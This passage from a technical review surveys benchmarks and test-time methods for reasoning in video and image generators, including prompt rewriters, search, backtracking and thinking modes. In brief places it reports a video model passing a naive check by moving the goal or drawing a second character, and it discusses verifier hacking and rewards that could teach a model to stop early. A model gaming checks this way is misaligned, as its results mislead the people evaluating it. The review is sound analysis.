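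They also tested seven tasks more systematically, mostly with up to ten attempts per problem, and compared Veo 3 with Veo 2, released about three months earlier. On five-by-five mazes, Veo 3 found a legal route within ten attempts 78% of the time, compared with 14% for Veo 2. These are pass@10 figures, and by the formula for pass@k, Veo 3's 78% is compatible with a single-attempt success rate anywhere from 14% to 78%.

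Other results varied:

- When the task was to line up all the animals in a picture, Veo 3 produced the right number up to 93% of the time within ten attempts, while Veo 2 did about as well as chance.
- In edge detection, Veo 3 scored 0.77, against 0.90 for the best specialised model.
- In visual analogies, Veo 3 could copy a change of colour or size. On reflections and rotations, both Veo models did worse than random guessing, so taking a vote over many samples would probably not help.

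Where possible, Wiedemer and colleagues scored both the best frame in each clip and the last one. The last frame can be worse because Veo tends to keep animating after it has finished the task. The best-frame score is a ceiling, because nobody can pick out that frame without already knowing the answer. Scores also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When the task was to complete a symmetrical pattern, the best and worst prompts differed by 40 points for familiar shapes and 64 for random patterns. The researchers therefore describe their results as a lower bound on what the model can do, although reporting the best frame and the best of ten attempts raises the scores.

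Solving a maze doesn't always require a video. Nano Banana, Google's image editor, matched or beat Veo 3 on rectangular mazes but failed on irregular ones. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Veo 3 on small mazes written as text, but fell behind on nine-by-nine mazes and did poorly when given the maze as an image.

### Sora 2 and the gain from voting

*Thinking with Video* (Tong, Mou and colleagues, 2025) compared Sora 2, OpenAI's video model, with language models that can read images. (A different Tong led the comparison of DPO and GRPO.) The table shows accuracy in percent.

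| Task | Sora 2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging geometry by eye | 40.2 | 26.5 | 29.7 | 35.1 |
| Completing symmetrical patterns | 81.9 | 94.9 | 98.5 | 80.1 |
| Mazes | 13.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Abstract grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1.3 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 5.3 |
| All visual tasks | 40.4 | 41.3 | 42.6 | 43.8 |
| All tasks based on text | 68.6 | 82.3 | 83.2 | 81.1 |

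Sora 2 did best on the geometry puzzles, where drawing helps. In one puzzle, for example, it can draw a reflected ray to find the point the ray passes through. The 1,050 geometry puzzles were multiple-choice, and the model marked its choice in red.

Its lead depends on how the researchers read the answer. The 40.2% comes from sampling frames throughout the clip and taking the option marked most often. Reading only the last frame gives 33.4%, below Claude's score. Tong and colleagues explain that some clips end in colour bars or a black screen. Using the spoken answer gives 28.0%.

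Voting works on such puzzles because several clips can mark the same option. On Arc Connect puzzles, accuracy rose from 68% for one clip to 90% for the most common answer among five. If each clip had an independent 68% chance of being right, at least three of five would be right 81% of the time. The rest of the gain could come from wrong votes being spread over several options. Voting didn't help with the spoken answers, where accuracy stayed at 12%.

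### A hidden language model

Tong and colleagues also gave Sora 2 written problems. Its spoken answers were right on 98.9% of school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 92.0% of harder ones from the MATH dataset. When they changed the numbers in the problems, it scored 100% and 91%, so memorised answers probably don't explain the result.

The written working in the clips was much worse. The researchers read 115 clips in which the spoken and on-screen answers were both right. Only 14% showed fully correct working, and 43% contained working that was unreadable or illogical. If the model were solving the problems through the frames it generated, such working should rarely lead to correct answers.

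A more likely source is a prompt rewriter, a language model that expands the user's prompt before the video model receives it. Outsiders can't control Sora 2's rewriter, if it has one, but Alibaba's Wan 2.5 lets users switch its rewriter off. The table shows how often the last frame of a Wan 2.5 clip contained the right answer.

| Problems | Rewriter on | Rewriter off |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 78.4% | 0% |
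| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.1% | 0% |
| Questions with pictures (MMMU) | 47.0% | 2.0% |

The rewriter solves the problem, as a reasoning language model does in its think block, and passes the solution to the video model as a script. The video model then draws the text. Tong and colleagues suspect that Sora 2 works the same way on text problems.

The same doubt affects the Veo 3 study, because Google's service also uses a rewriter. Wiedemer and colleagues treat the rewriter and the generator as one system, and acknowledge that the language model probably solved some tasks, such as Sudoku. For mazes, symmetry and robot navigation, they checked that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably find the answer from the picture alone. That is reasonable evidence that the video model contributed something on those three tasks, but it doesn't extend to the others.

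### Two stricter benchmarks

Guo, Chen and colleagues (October 2025) concluded in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* that video models were "not yet reliable" as reasoners on their own. Their benchmark, MME-CoF, has 59 prompts in 12 categories, including geometry, physics and reading charts. Each model generated six clips per prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded them from 0 to 4 on five criteria.

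Sora 2 had the highest average score, 1.72, compared with 1.45 for Veo 3 and 0.64 for Kling's first model. These averages partly reflect how smooth the footage is. Sora 2 scored 2.32 for visual stability but only 0.59 for following the instructions, and stability accounted for about three-quarters of Kling's total. With about five prompts per category, differences between categories mean little.

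Veo 3 could trace a short path with few branches, but on a long route with many branches, nearly every clip contained wrong turns or jumps. In another task, it repeatedly moved towards an eye-catching cell in the centre of the grid instead of following the listed steps.

*RULER-Bench* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 622 prompts that depend on an unstated rule. For example, a video of sodium dropped into phenolphthalein solution should show fizzing and the liquid turning red. OpenAI's o3 answered a checklist of questions about each clip, and its answers matched human annotators' answers on 85% of the 813 questions the annotators checked.

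Veo 3.1 had the highest score for following the rules, 48.9 out of 100, compared with its 86.7 for visual quality. No model scored above 20 for following the rules in the games category, which includes tasks such as giving checkmate in chess.

*RULER-Bench* also tests video models on prompts that include the expected outcome, so the models don't have to work it out. The researchers used o3 to rewrite the prompts and left out the games. The table gives the scores for following the rules.

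| Type of rule | Veo 3.1 | Veo 3.1, outcome in prompt | Sora 2 | Sora 2, outcome in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 51.0 | 62.6 | 47.1 | 55.5 |
| Visual patterns | 48.9 | 52.6 | 28.5 | 36.1 |
| Meaning of phrases | 67.6 | 72.2 | 53.7 | 63.4 |
| Hypothetical worlds | 46.8 | 58.1 | 41.4 | 63.4 |
| Human customs | 61.2 | 67.4 | 56.8 | 65.2 |

Every score rises, so some failures come from missing information about what should happen. But none reaches 73, so the models often fail to show an outcome even when the prompt describes it, just as image generators often fail to draw the requested number of objects. The experiment also shows how much a hidden prompt rewriter could raise a product's score without any change to the video model.

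### Scores in 2026

*VGI-Bench* and *VBVR-Pro* both appeared in August 2026 and cover newer models. VGI-Bench has 27 tasks with realistic pictures, and a Gemini model grades the clips. VBVR-Pro tests 100 kinds of puzzle, mostly schematic, and instead of an AI judge it uses programs that locate objects and compare them with the known solution. Its predecessor, *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026), also graded clips by fixed rules, which is possible because most of its puzzles have one correct answer.

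| Model | VGI-Bench (out of 100) | VBVR-Pro (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 (ByteDance) | 51.0 | 0.499 |
| MiniMax-H3 | 44.4 | not tested |
| Kling 3.0 (Kuaishou) | 44.0 | 0.392 |
| Sora 2 | 36.7 | not tested |
| Veo 3.1 | 32.0 | 0.309 |

Sora 2 led MME-CoF in October 2025, but newer models have since overtaken it. On the science videos of *Sci-VBench* (2026), Sora 2 also ranks below Veo 3.1, Seedance 2.0 and Gemini Omni Flash. Gemini Omni Flash, a Google model from June 2026, scores highest of the four.

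Video models rank differently on different benchmarks. Veo 3.1 beat Sora 2 on RULER-Bench but lost to it on VGI-Bench. In *From Evaluation to Enhancement* (2026), Veo 3.1 and Seedance 2.0 have nearly equal scores of 3.55 and 3.52. Xu and colleagues list scores for Veo 3.1 ranging from 24 on one outside benchmark to 76 on another. A single percentage is therefore weak evidence of how well video models reason in general.

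The way VGI-Bench (He et al.) chose its tasks also affects its scores. It tested several leading models on two easy examples of each proposed task, and kept the task only if at least one model succeeded and at least one failed. This is a sensible way to compare models, but it excludes tasks that all or none of them can do, so the average score doesn't measure general ability.

VBVR-Pro also compares video models with image models. Google's image model Nano Banana Pro scored 0.564 overall, higher than any video model that had no training on the benchmark's puzzles. Video models did better on tasks that involve moving and rotating objects. Seedance 2.0 scored 0.44 and 0.59 on these tasks in the two halves of the benchmark, while Nano Banana Pro scored about 0.25 in both. So generating video seems to help when motion is part of the answer. Training on the benchmark's kinds of puzzle raises video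 models' scores considerably, to 0.67 for the best model.

### How far to trust the graders

AI judges grade MME-CoF, RULER-Bench and VGI-Bench, and Xu and colleagues found that such judges can be inaccurate and inconsistent. In a colour-mixing puzzle, three judges gave at least 0.80 to a ball of the wrong colour, which the researchers' own scoring program gave 0.40. In a pattern puzzle, a correct answer got 0.94 from the program and between 0.24 and 0.80 from the judges. When the researchers ran six judges twice on the same clips with randomness turned off, the scores changed for between 55% and 93% of the clips, depending on the judge.

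They also compared the graders with human preferences between pairs of clips. Their programs agreed with individual human votes slightly more than 60% of the time, a modest advantage over GPT-5.5, which agreed 54% of the time. Because the humans disagreed with one another, the highest possible agreement was about 77%. The programs' clearer advantage is that they always give the same clip the same score. For mazes, they multiply the results of the separate checks, so one wall crossing lowers the whole score sharply.

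### Familiar puzzles and new ones

Mazes, Sudokus and symmetrical patterns are common online, and companies don't publish their training videos. A model may therefore have seen many solved examples. Hochlehnert and colleagues dealt with this by inventing a task. It replaces each pixel's red, green and blue values, which run from 0 to 255, by

red = 255 − blue, green = green, blue = (red + 128) mod 256

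with the old values on the right-hand side. A pixel with values (200, 100, 50) becomes (205, 100, 72).

The prompt stated this rule in words, but with no examples, the edited clips from Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 were about as far from the correct result as the unedited originals. For still images, one worked example lowered the error in 31 of 32 prompt layouts, and more examples usually lowered it further. The model picked up the transformation better from a picture of the result than from a description.

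That is real learning from context, but it helped less on puzzles. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested Gemini Omni 1.1 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 on 50 of the VBVR-Pro tasks. Giving the models up to five examples reduced the error only slightly, within the margin of uncertainty. On mazes, Gemini Omni 1.1 needed five examples to improve clearly, while more examples could make Seedance 2.5 worse, because models sometimes blend the layouts of several examples. Selecting the best of many clips also helps more when the prompt contains examples, at least on the colour task and with a perfect verifier.

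A puzzle's visual style also matters. *VGI-Bench* found that scenes collapsed and rules were ignored more often with abstract drawings than with realistic versions of the same tasks. A low score on a schematic maze can therefore reflect an unfamiliar style as well as poor planning.

### The same puzzles for coding agents

If video is a good medium for reasoning, video models should have an advantage on puzzles designed for them. In *Solve Vision with Code*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving the VBVR-Pro puzzles to coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs. Each agent received the same first frame and prompt as a video model and had to write a program that drew the answer clip. The agents could not use image or video generators, and VBVR-Pro's official scoring programs graded the clips.

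| System | Moving and rotating objects | Locating and comparing objects | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 0.908 | 0.942 | 0.923 |
| Claude Code with Fable 5.1 | 0.933 | 0.934 | 0.894 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.884 | 0.960 | 0.893 |
| Best video model, trained on these kinds of puzzle | 0.840 | 0.488 | 0.670 |

The comparison doesn't hold compute equal, since an agent had up to 30 minutes per puzzle and could run and revise its program before submitting. Luo and colleagues also warn that tasks about locating objects favour code, which can measure a picture exactly. The video model comes closest to the agents on motion, which it can learn from ordinary footage.

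These results also weaken the earlier check on prompt rewriting. A 2025 language model failed on the same maze pictures, so Wiedemer and colleagues could argue that Veo 3 itself had solved the mazes. Language models that can run code now solve most puzzles of this kind, so a similar check on a new product might no longer rule out help from its hidden language model. Switching off the rewriter, as Wan 2.5 allows, is a more direct test.

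## Search and training experiments on video models

Researchers have also used extra compute to make video models produce clips that look better and match the prompt more closely, or clips that are correct, such as one in which a ball reaches the end of a maze without crossing a wall. A learned model of human taste can rank clips by looks, but judging whether a clip is correct requires checking what happens in the frames.

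### Better-looking video

Video-T1 (2025) applied best-of-N to video, with several reward models scoring the clips. It also has a version for autoregressive video models, called Tree-of-Frames, which branches while the model generates the frames in order and drops weak branches along the way.

Best-of-N discards every clip but one, although a rejected clip may have only one flaw, such as stiff motion in an otherwise good scene. *Test-Time Scaling for Video Diffusion Models via Diagnosis-Guided Candidate Recycling* (He, Duan and colleagues, 2026) introduces GEARS, a method that repairs some of these clips instead. GEARS generates six clips, drops the two that match the prompt worst, and repairs the two with the weakest motion. A language model that can read images looks at four frames from each weak clip and rewrites the prompt to address the flaw. The system then adds noise to the clip, up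 to a level of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and denoises it with the new prompt. A second round does the same for visual quality at a noise level of 0.3, which leaves the layout and motion mostly unchanged.

The table shows scores on VBench, a set of automatic tests of video quality and how well videos match their prompts. The search methods used 900 to 1,000 function evaluations per prompt, about as many as it takes to generate ten ordinary clips.

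| Method | Quality | Prompt match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 1.3B, one clip | 0.847 | 0.708 | 0.819 |
| With EvoSearch | 0.848 | 0.704 | 0.819 |
| With Video-T1 | 0.849 | 0.751 | 0.829 |
| With GEARS | 0.855 | 0.766 | 0.838 |
| Wan 14B, one clip | 0.856 | 0.761 | 0.837 |

VBench's total score counts quality four times as heavily as prompt match. Even so, about 85% of Video-T1's gain and two-thirds of GEARS's gain came from prompt match, so search mostly found clips that showed what the prompt asked for. VBench does not use VideoAlign, the learned score that guided GEARS, which makes these gains more credible. In a blind test with 100 comparisons per rival, people preferred GEARS to Video-T1 by 68 to 18 and to a single clip from the larger model by 68 to 29.

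The small model with GEARS takes about as much compute to run as the larger model, Wan 14B. It took 190 seconds to generate two seconds of video on one H100 chip, compared with 200 seconds for a single clip from Wan 14B, and the two used nearly the same number of arithmetic operations. GEARS on the small model is therefore mainly useful to people whose hardware can't hold the larger one. With a compute budget of only four clips, Video-T1 did better than GEARS. On Wan 14B, GEARS raised the total score by 0.006, a third of its gain on the small model.

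Streaming models produce a video in short chunks, with only a few denoising steps each, so a search can compare candidates after each chunk. *Stream-T1* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies such a search to LongLive, a streaming version of Wan 1.3B. The system keeps several partial videos, draws several next chunks for each, and keeps the best. One scorer rates the individual frames and another rates the last ten chunks together. Each new chunk starts from a mixture of fresh noise and the noise that produced a good earlier chunk, using EvoSearch's mutation formula. The scores also determine which old chunks stay in the model's memory.

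On 30-second videos, the score for keeping the subject consistent rose from 97.9 to 98.1 with best-of-N and to 98.4 with Stream-T1. The aesthetic score rose from 61.6 to 62.0 and 62.1, respectively, and VideoAlign's motion score from −0.002 to 0.062 and 0.226. However, VideoAlign is one of the scorers that can guide the search. Tu and colleagues describe the motion gain as 11,400%, but that percentage means little because the score started so close to zero. Most of the benefit came from selection. Without the scoring step, the system did no better than plain LongLive on looks and prompt match. The comparison with best-of-N does not include running times.

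Rewriting the prompt can improve results more than generating extra clips, as it did for image editing. In Song, Pfister and Song's *VQQA* (2026), a vision-language model writes questions about a clip, answers them, and uses the worst answers to rewrite the prompt. After four rounds, the open model CogVideoX-5B scored 53.5% on T2V-CompBench, which tests whether videos combine objects, actions and attributes correctly. Picking the best of five clips scored between 46.6% and 48.7%, depending on the judge. The starting score of 41.9% comes from the benchmark's leaderboard, so the gain of 11.6 points may include differences in testing. A prompt optimizer that doesn't use the video reached 48.6%, which suggests much of the gain comes from better wording. In both GEARS and VQQA, a language model finds the faults and the video model only generates new clips.

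### The route settles in the first few steps

Correct video is a harder goal because of how a diffusion model arrives at its answer. Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026), in *Video Models Reason Early*, studied this with Frozen Lake, a grid game in which an elf must reach a gift without stepping into a lake. At any denoising step, the network's output gives an estimate of the finished clip:

estimated clip = xₜ − t · v

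Here xₜ is the noisy video at noise level t and v is the predicted direction. The researchers decoded this estimate at each step, recorded which grid cells contained motion, and compared them with the finished clip. For Wan 2.2 with 14 billion parameters, the similarity on four-by-four mazes averaged 93% after 5 of 40 steps and was close to 100% after 10. The remaining steps sharpened the picture but rarely changed the route.

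They also added fresh noise to partly denoised clips and completed the denoising again. The new routes differed from the old ones by at most 25% on their measure, compared with 68% for clips from different seeds. Extra compute on later denoising steps is therefore unlikely to correct a wrong route.

The finding also suggests a better way to search. Newman and colleagues run many seeds for only five steps, score the estimated clips, and finish the best ones. 400 function evaluations are enough to finish ten clips with best-of-N, or to draft 73 and finish one with this method. The step verifier for Show-o failed on blurry, partly generated images, but here the verifier only has to track the elf.

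The table shows the percentage of mazes that the model solved in at least one of the two clips the method selected. The last column adds chaining, which starts a new clip from the last frame of a clip with a valid partial route. Chaining allows up to three clips in a row and so up to three times the compute.

| Maze size | Best-of-N | Early drafts | Early drafts and chaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 86.8% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
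| 6 × 6 | 43.6% | 55.1% | 88.5% |
| 8 × 8 | 22.1% | 33.8% | 46.8% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.9% | 19.7% | 22.5% |

Route length affects success much more than the number of lakes. Wan reliably solved routes of up to nine moves, but its success rate fell below 10% at 13 moves. On routes of 10 to 13 moves, best-of-N solved 7% of mazes, early drafts 16%, and drafts with chaining 67%. On longer routes, chaining raised the rate only from 2% to 15% because errors built up from clip to clip.

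When a route was too long to fit in the clip, Wan sometimes moved the gift closer to the elf or drew a second elf next to the gift. Such clips would pass a check on whether an elf reaches the gift, so the researchers' scoring rejects clips in which the gift moves.

The verifier in these experiments uses the positions of the elf, the gift and the lakes, but it doesn't compute a route. On eight-by-eight mazes, it picked a successful clip as often as a perfect verifier would have. The video model proposes the solutions and causes most of the remaining failures.

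### Longer clips

A longer clip also gives the model more room to show a route. In *Thinking in Frames*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 5-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.2 on mazes from three-by-three to six-by-six, then tested it on larger mazes and longer routes. It solved 96% of mazes like those in training, 90% of seven-by-seven mazes and 80% of eight-by-eight ones. It also solved between 32% and 44% of mazes with routes longer than any in training. A vision-language model fine-tuned to answer in text solved 58% of mazes like those in training, about 20% of the larger ones and none with the longer routes.

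Accuracy on the unfamiliar mazes rose steadily as clip length increased from 61 to 121 frames. At 141 frames, accuracy on long routes fell but stayed above its level at 81 frames, the length the model normally uses. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to the network's position encoding, which works less well far beyond the length used in training. In some long clips, the marker started in the wrong direction, stopped and turned back, although the training clips contained no such corrections.

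They call this a test-time scaling law for video, but the comparison with language models is loose. A longer chain of thought adds passes through the network, whereas a longer clip makes each pass bigger without adding denoising steps.

Part of the gain could come from having enough frames to reach the goal. Li and colleagues tested this by varying the number of frames per move. Seven or more worked better than five even on routes of ordinary length, so having enough frames to reach the goal doesn't explain the whole gain. Smaller movements between frames may also be easier to draw without cutting through a wall, which would improve the drawing rather than the planning.

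The benefit didn't extend to tangrams, puzzles in which the model must fit seven shapes into an outline. More frames didn't significantly improve results, and the pieces tended to lose their shape as they moved. In the easiest version that required moving pieces, an image editor that drew only the final arrangement solved 76% of unseen puzzles, compared with 61% for the video model.

### Restarting from the last good frame

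Generating more clips helps little when the same kinds of mistake recur. If a route has four difficult stretches and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, a complete clip is right 0.8% of the time. The best of 20 clips is then right about 15% of the time, even with a perfect verifier. A system that kept the correct stretches and retried from the first mistake would complete the route within 20 attempts about 95% of the time. Neither approach works if the model always fails on one of the stretches.

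Jun, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Backtracking Search for Test-time Generative Video Reasoning*, built a system that retries in this way:

1. The video model generates several complete clips from the puzzle's first frame.
2. A program that knows the rules checks each clip frame by frame and finds the first illegal move.
3. The system keeps the frames before the mistake. It rounds down to a multiple of four because the model compresses frames in groups of four, so if frame 30 contains the first error, the system keeps 28 frames.
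4. The program ranks the saved openings, and the video model generates several continuations of the best one.
5. The system checks the continuations and repeats the process until a clip solves the puzzle or the budget runs out.

Ordinary video models can only start from a single frame, so the researchers fine-tuned the 5-billion-parameter Wan 2.2 for each game, gradually increasing the number of finished frames it had to continue from.

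The table compares the method with best-of-20. Both could generate at most 20 clips or continuations per puzzle, and the same rules determined success.

| Game | Best-of-20 | Backtracking |
|---|---|---|
| 2D maze, hard | 60.0% | 81.0% |
| 3D maze, hard | 93.7% | 95.3% |
| Sliding puzzle, hard | 81.3% | 88.7% |
| Sokoban, hard | 78.3% | 79.7% |
| Keys and doors, hard | 97.7% | 99.0% |
| Keys and doors, routes longer than in training | 0.7% | 22.7% |

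In the last row, backtracking solved 68 of 300 puzzles, all of them through a restarted clip. The method can therefore reach longer solutions in a familiar game, but this row doesn't test an unfamiliar one. In 2D mazes, 73% of the failed clips made their first mistake in the first fifth of the route, and best-of-N started each new clip just before that point. Backtracking's advantage is probably a little smaller than the table suggests, because Jun and colleagues tuned the balance between new clips and restarts for each game and reported the best setting.

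Restarting from a single frame repaired only one of 40 saved maze openings, all of which the full method had repaired. Choosing the openings this way favours the full method, and chaining from a single frame did work on Frozen Lake. Jun and colleagues argue that a single frame loses the motion leading up to it.

The rule-checking program never supplies the next move, so the video model still has to find the rest of the route. The program does more of the reasoning in some games than in others. In a maze, it only detects when the marker hits a wall. In Sokoban, a player can push a box into a corner and lose the game many moves before it ends. The Sokoban checker runs its own search to detect such positions and count the remaining moves, so part of the planning happens outside the video model. This search raised the success rate by 4 to 10 points over a checker that only measured how far a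 clip got.

The method also worked with less exact checks. On a navigation benchmark, with a learned predictor of the correct path as the checker, backtracking raised the overall score from 0.473 to 0.511 with a budget of five. On robot tasks, with a physics simulator used to check the result, it raised success from 49% to 53%. When the researchers randomised the appearance of the scenes and gave both methods a budget of three, backtracking reached 16% and best-of-N reached 15%. The gap was small because the model rarely got near the target, which left little to repair.

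*ReaForest* combines a similar search with training. The video model learns the basic skill of spatial planning from about 27,000 examples. At test time, the system grows several branches of a solution, checks them against smaller constraints, and uses the results to recover from mistakes. It beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sora 2 on spatial planning, but neither had the same specialised training, so the comparison doesn't show how much the search contributes. The constraint checker also guides any self-correction in the finished clips.

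### A language model as planner and checker

*CollabVR* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, for tasks where no one has written down rules that a program could check. Gemini plans one action, the video model generates a short clip of it, and Gemini checks the clip. If the clip fails, Gemini rewrites the instruction, for example to circle the red square and not the yellow one, and the video model generates the clip again. If the clip passes, its last frame becomes the start of the next action. The system plans at most three actions and allows three attempts at each.

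The researchers used VBVR-Bench, the rule-graded predecessor of VBVR-Pro. Their main generator was a version of Wan 2.2 already fine-tuned on the kinds of puzzles in the benchmark.

| Method | Video generated per puzzle | Familiar kinds of puzzle | Unfamiliar kinds of puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clip | 3.7 seconds | 0.762 | 0.577 |
| Best-of-4, chosen by Gemini | 14.8 seconds | 0.789 | 0.622 |
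| CollabVR | 10.9 seconds | 0.819 | 0.696 |

The gain was largest on unfamiliar kinds of puzzle, where CollabVR also generated less video than best-of-4. On Gen-ViRe, a benchmark of 72 tasks, the score rose from 0.391 to 0.531 for the same generator and from 0.481 to 0.550 for Veo 3.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded that benchmark, so this result is weaker evidence than the one scored by fixed rules.

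The language model does much of the reasoning here. On Gen-ViRe, planning alone added 0.120 to the score, while checking and retrying alone added 0.045. Given a prompt with several actions, such as making a cup of tea, a video model tends to show only the first unless something breaks the task down. But the video model still has to carry out each action in one clip. With planning but no checking, Veo 3.1 scored 0.446, below its single-clip score.

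CollabVR's gains were smallest on visual analogies and abstract patterns. Kim and colleagues conclude that the system can't add an ability that the video model lacks.

### Adjusting the model for one task

Changing the generator itself might remove that limit. In *VLMs are Good Teachers for Video Reasoning via Adaptive Test-Time Optimization*, Cheng, Hou and colleagues (2026) change it separately for every request. A small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, reads the task and writes yes-or-no questions. One covers the goal, such as whether a ball reaches a green area, and the others cover the rules, such as whether the ball stays in one piece and avoids the walls. The system then makes a quick draft of the video and measures how confidently the vision-language model answers "yes".

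Both models are neural networks, so the system can calculate how a small change to the video model's weights would affect that confidence. It adjusts a small set of added weights for at most 40 steps, stopping early if confidence reaches about 80%, and then generates the final clip. The draft takes one denoising step, enough to show the planned motion because the researchers use a version of Wan 2.2 trained to generate a clip in four steps.

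| Method | Seconds per task | VBVR-Bench | Unfamiliar kinds of puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clip | 14 | 0.666 | 0.640 |
| Best-of-5 | 70 | 0.683 | 0.653 |
| Prompt rewriting (VideoTPO) | 57 | 0.634 | 0.597 |
| Adjusting the weights for each task | 69 | 0.781 | 0.759 |

Best-of-5 selected clips using the benchmark's own score, so a real verifier would gain even less than the 0.017 shown. Five seeds rarely produced a much better answer, which is strong evidence that the errors are systematic. Adjusting the weights gained about seven times as much in the same time, and as much on unfamiliar kinds of puzzle as on familiar ones. On most of RULER-Bench, it raised the score from 46.4 to 68.2, compared with 49.1 for best-of-5.

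Optimising directly against a model's answer risks verifier hacking. But VBVR-Bench's scores come from separate programs, and they rose until about 16 to 20 steps and then stayed nearly level, so the improvement is probably real. The questions had to cover the rules as well as the goal. Without the questions about rules, the score fell to 0.758, and in one clip a hand brought in a second snail instead of making the first one crawl to the moist area.

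In this system, the vision-language model sets the conditions for success but does not plan a route. The adjustment continues until the video model's draft meets those conditions. The video model finds the motion, but only with detailed outside feedback on what is wrong.

### Reinforcement learning on video

Reinforcement learning avoids the repeated training computation needed to adjust the weights for every request. DanceGRPO (2025) applied GRPO to both image and video generators. A learned score for appearance is a suitable reward for making video look better, but training for correct video needs a reward based on the rules of the task.

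An ablation by Cheng and colleagues gives a small test of this. They trained the same video model with Flow-GRPO before testing, using a vision-language model's judgment as the reward, and made no adjustments for individual tasks. They also tried a second training method that, like their main one, directly calculates how the weights affect the judge's answer.

| Version of the model | VBVR-Bench | Familiar kinds of puzzle | Unfamiliar kinds of puzzle |
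|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.666 | 0.692 | 0.640 |
| After Flow-GRPO | 0.681 | 0.707 | 0.655 |
| After training on the judge's gradient | 0.688 | 0.716 | 0.660 |
| Adjusted separately for each task | 0.781 | 0.803 | 0.759 |

Flow-GRPO raised the score by 0.015 on both familiar and unfamiliar puzzles, so the gain carried over but was small. With one clip, the trained model scores 0.681, the same as the untrained model when the benchmark picks the best of four. That looks like sharpening, but training could have made some kind of puzzle newly solvable without this being visible in the average, and the ablation results don't include how many prompts went from never solved to solved.

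The small gain may also be due more to the reward than to the method. A vision-language model judges less exactly than the programs that check every frame in Jun and colleagues' games. Such a program could also supply the reward, as answer checks did in training R1. In the longer keys-and-doors puzzles, though, 20 complete clips almost never included a correct one, so a reward for finished solutions would give GRPO almost nothing to learn from. Partial credit for the legal moves before the first mistake would give GRPO a signal, but it could also teach a model to make a few safe moves and stop.

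## Evidence from released products

Companies have sold image generators with a "thinking" step since late 2025. These products are stronger than most of the models in the experiments above, and far more people use them. But outsiders can't replace a product's think block or freeze its renderer, and the companies publish little about how the thinking works.

### What a thinking mode contains

Google released Gemini 3 Pro Image, also called Nano Banana Pro, in November 2025. It is based on Gemini 3 Pro, a reasoning language model. Developers can let it look up facts with Google Search, as Fortin and Raisinghani explain in *Build with Nano Banana Pro, our Gemini 3 Pro Image model*.

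Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) reports Elo ratings, which turn people's preferences between images into a score. The card gives the new model's ratings only with Search on. The table's last column converts the new model's lead over the older Gemini 2.5 Flash Image into the share of comparisons it should win on the usual Elo scale.

| Task | Gemini 3 Pro Image | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Lead | Expected wins |
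|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in images | 1198 | 997 | 201 | 76% |
| Imitating a style | 1098 | 933 | 165 | 72% |
| Factual accuracy, educational images | 1169 | 1050 | 119 | 66% |
| Infographics | 1268 | 1162 | 106 | 65% |
| General prompts | 1094 | 1037 | 57 | 58% |
| Visual design | 1104 | 1083 | 21 | 53% |

The lead is larger on style, which needs neither facts nor much planning, than on factual accuracy and infographics, where reasoning and search should help most. A better renderer therefore probably accounts for a good part of the gain, although raters may also have missed some factual errors. The card still lists occasional confusion of left and right and limited 3D reasoning as weaknesses.

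OpenAI added a thinking mode to ChatGPT Images 2.0 on April 21, 2026. The mode can search the web, make up to eight images from one prompt, and double-check its output, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 With Thinking Capabilities and Better Text Rendering* (2026). The Decoder's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation* adds that Nano Banana Pro also reasons before it generates an image, and that OpenAI limited its thinking mode to paying subscribers. The eight images are meant to form a series with the same characters, such as the pages of a comic, so generating them is not quite a best-of-eight search.

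Researchers have separately tested something similar to each of these parts. Web search helped Gen-Searcher, written reasoning helped BAGEL, and checking and redrawing helped some models and harmed others. Thinking mode turns on several of these parts together, and OpenAI also trained the thinking model differently. If a picture improves when a user turns the mode on, the improvement could come from any of these parts or from the training.

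The early comparisons were also informal. The Decoder asked both modes for a horse riding an astronaut, the reverse of the usual picture. Both handled it well, and the thinking mode's image looked more like a photograph. The comparison used only one image per mode, and the difference was in realism, where written reasoning would not be expected to help.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* reports that Images 2.0 led the second-placed model by 242 points on Image Arena, where people vote between pairs of images, within 12 hours of its release. On the usual scale, that means winning about 80% of comparisons between the two. This is strong evidence that Images 2.0 was a better product than its rivals, but the new renderer could explain the lead as easily as the reasoning.

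Other companies have disclosed less. ByteDance advertises "deeper thinking" in Seedream 5.0 Lite, a smaller version of its image generator. In *Deeper Thinking More Accurate Generation Introducing Seedream 5 0 Lite* (2026), gen-ai.news guesses that this means either longer computation at test time or a hidden chain of thought.

Midjourney, an image service, began testing a thinking mode in October 2026. Users of its experimental site can reopen a finished picture and run it again with thinking, according to gen-ai.news' *Testing Thinking Mode* (2026). Midjourney has not explained whether the second run uses the first picture, writes a plan or just takes longer. User feedback on this test will be hard to interpret because people are most likely to rerun pictures that disappointed them, and a second attempt at an unlucky picture tends to look better even if the method is the same.

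### Forbidden images with and without thinking

OpenAI compared the two modes of Images 2.0 on safety but not on quality. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a test with prompts written to elicit images that the company's policies forbid, such as violent or sexual ones. An automated grader judged each image ten times and used the consensus. OpenAI then checked how many of the violating images its two safety filters, one for prompts and one for images, would have caught.

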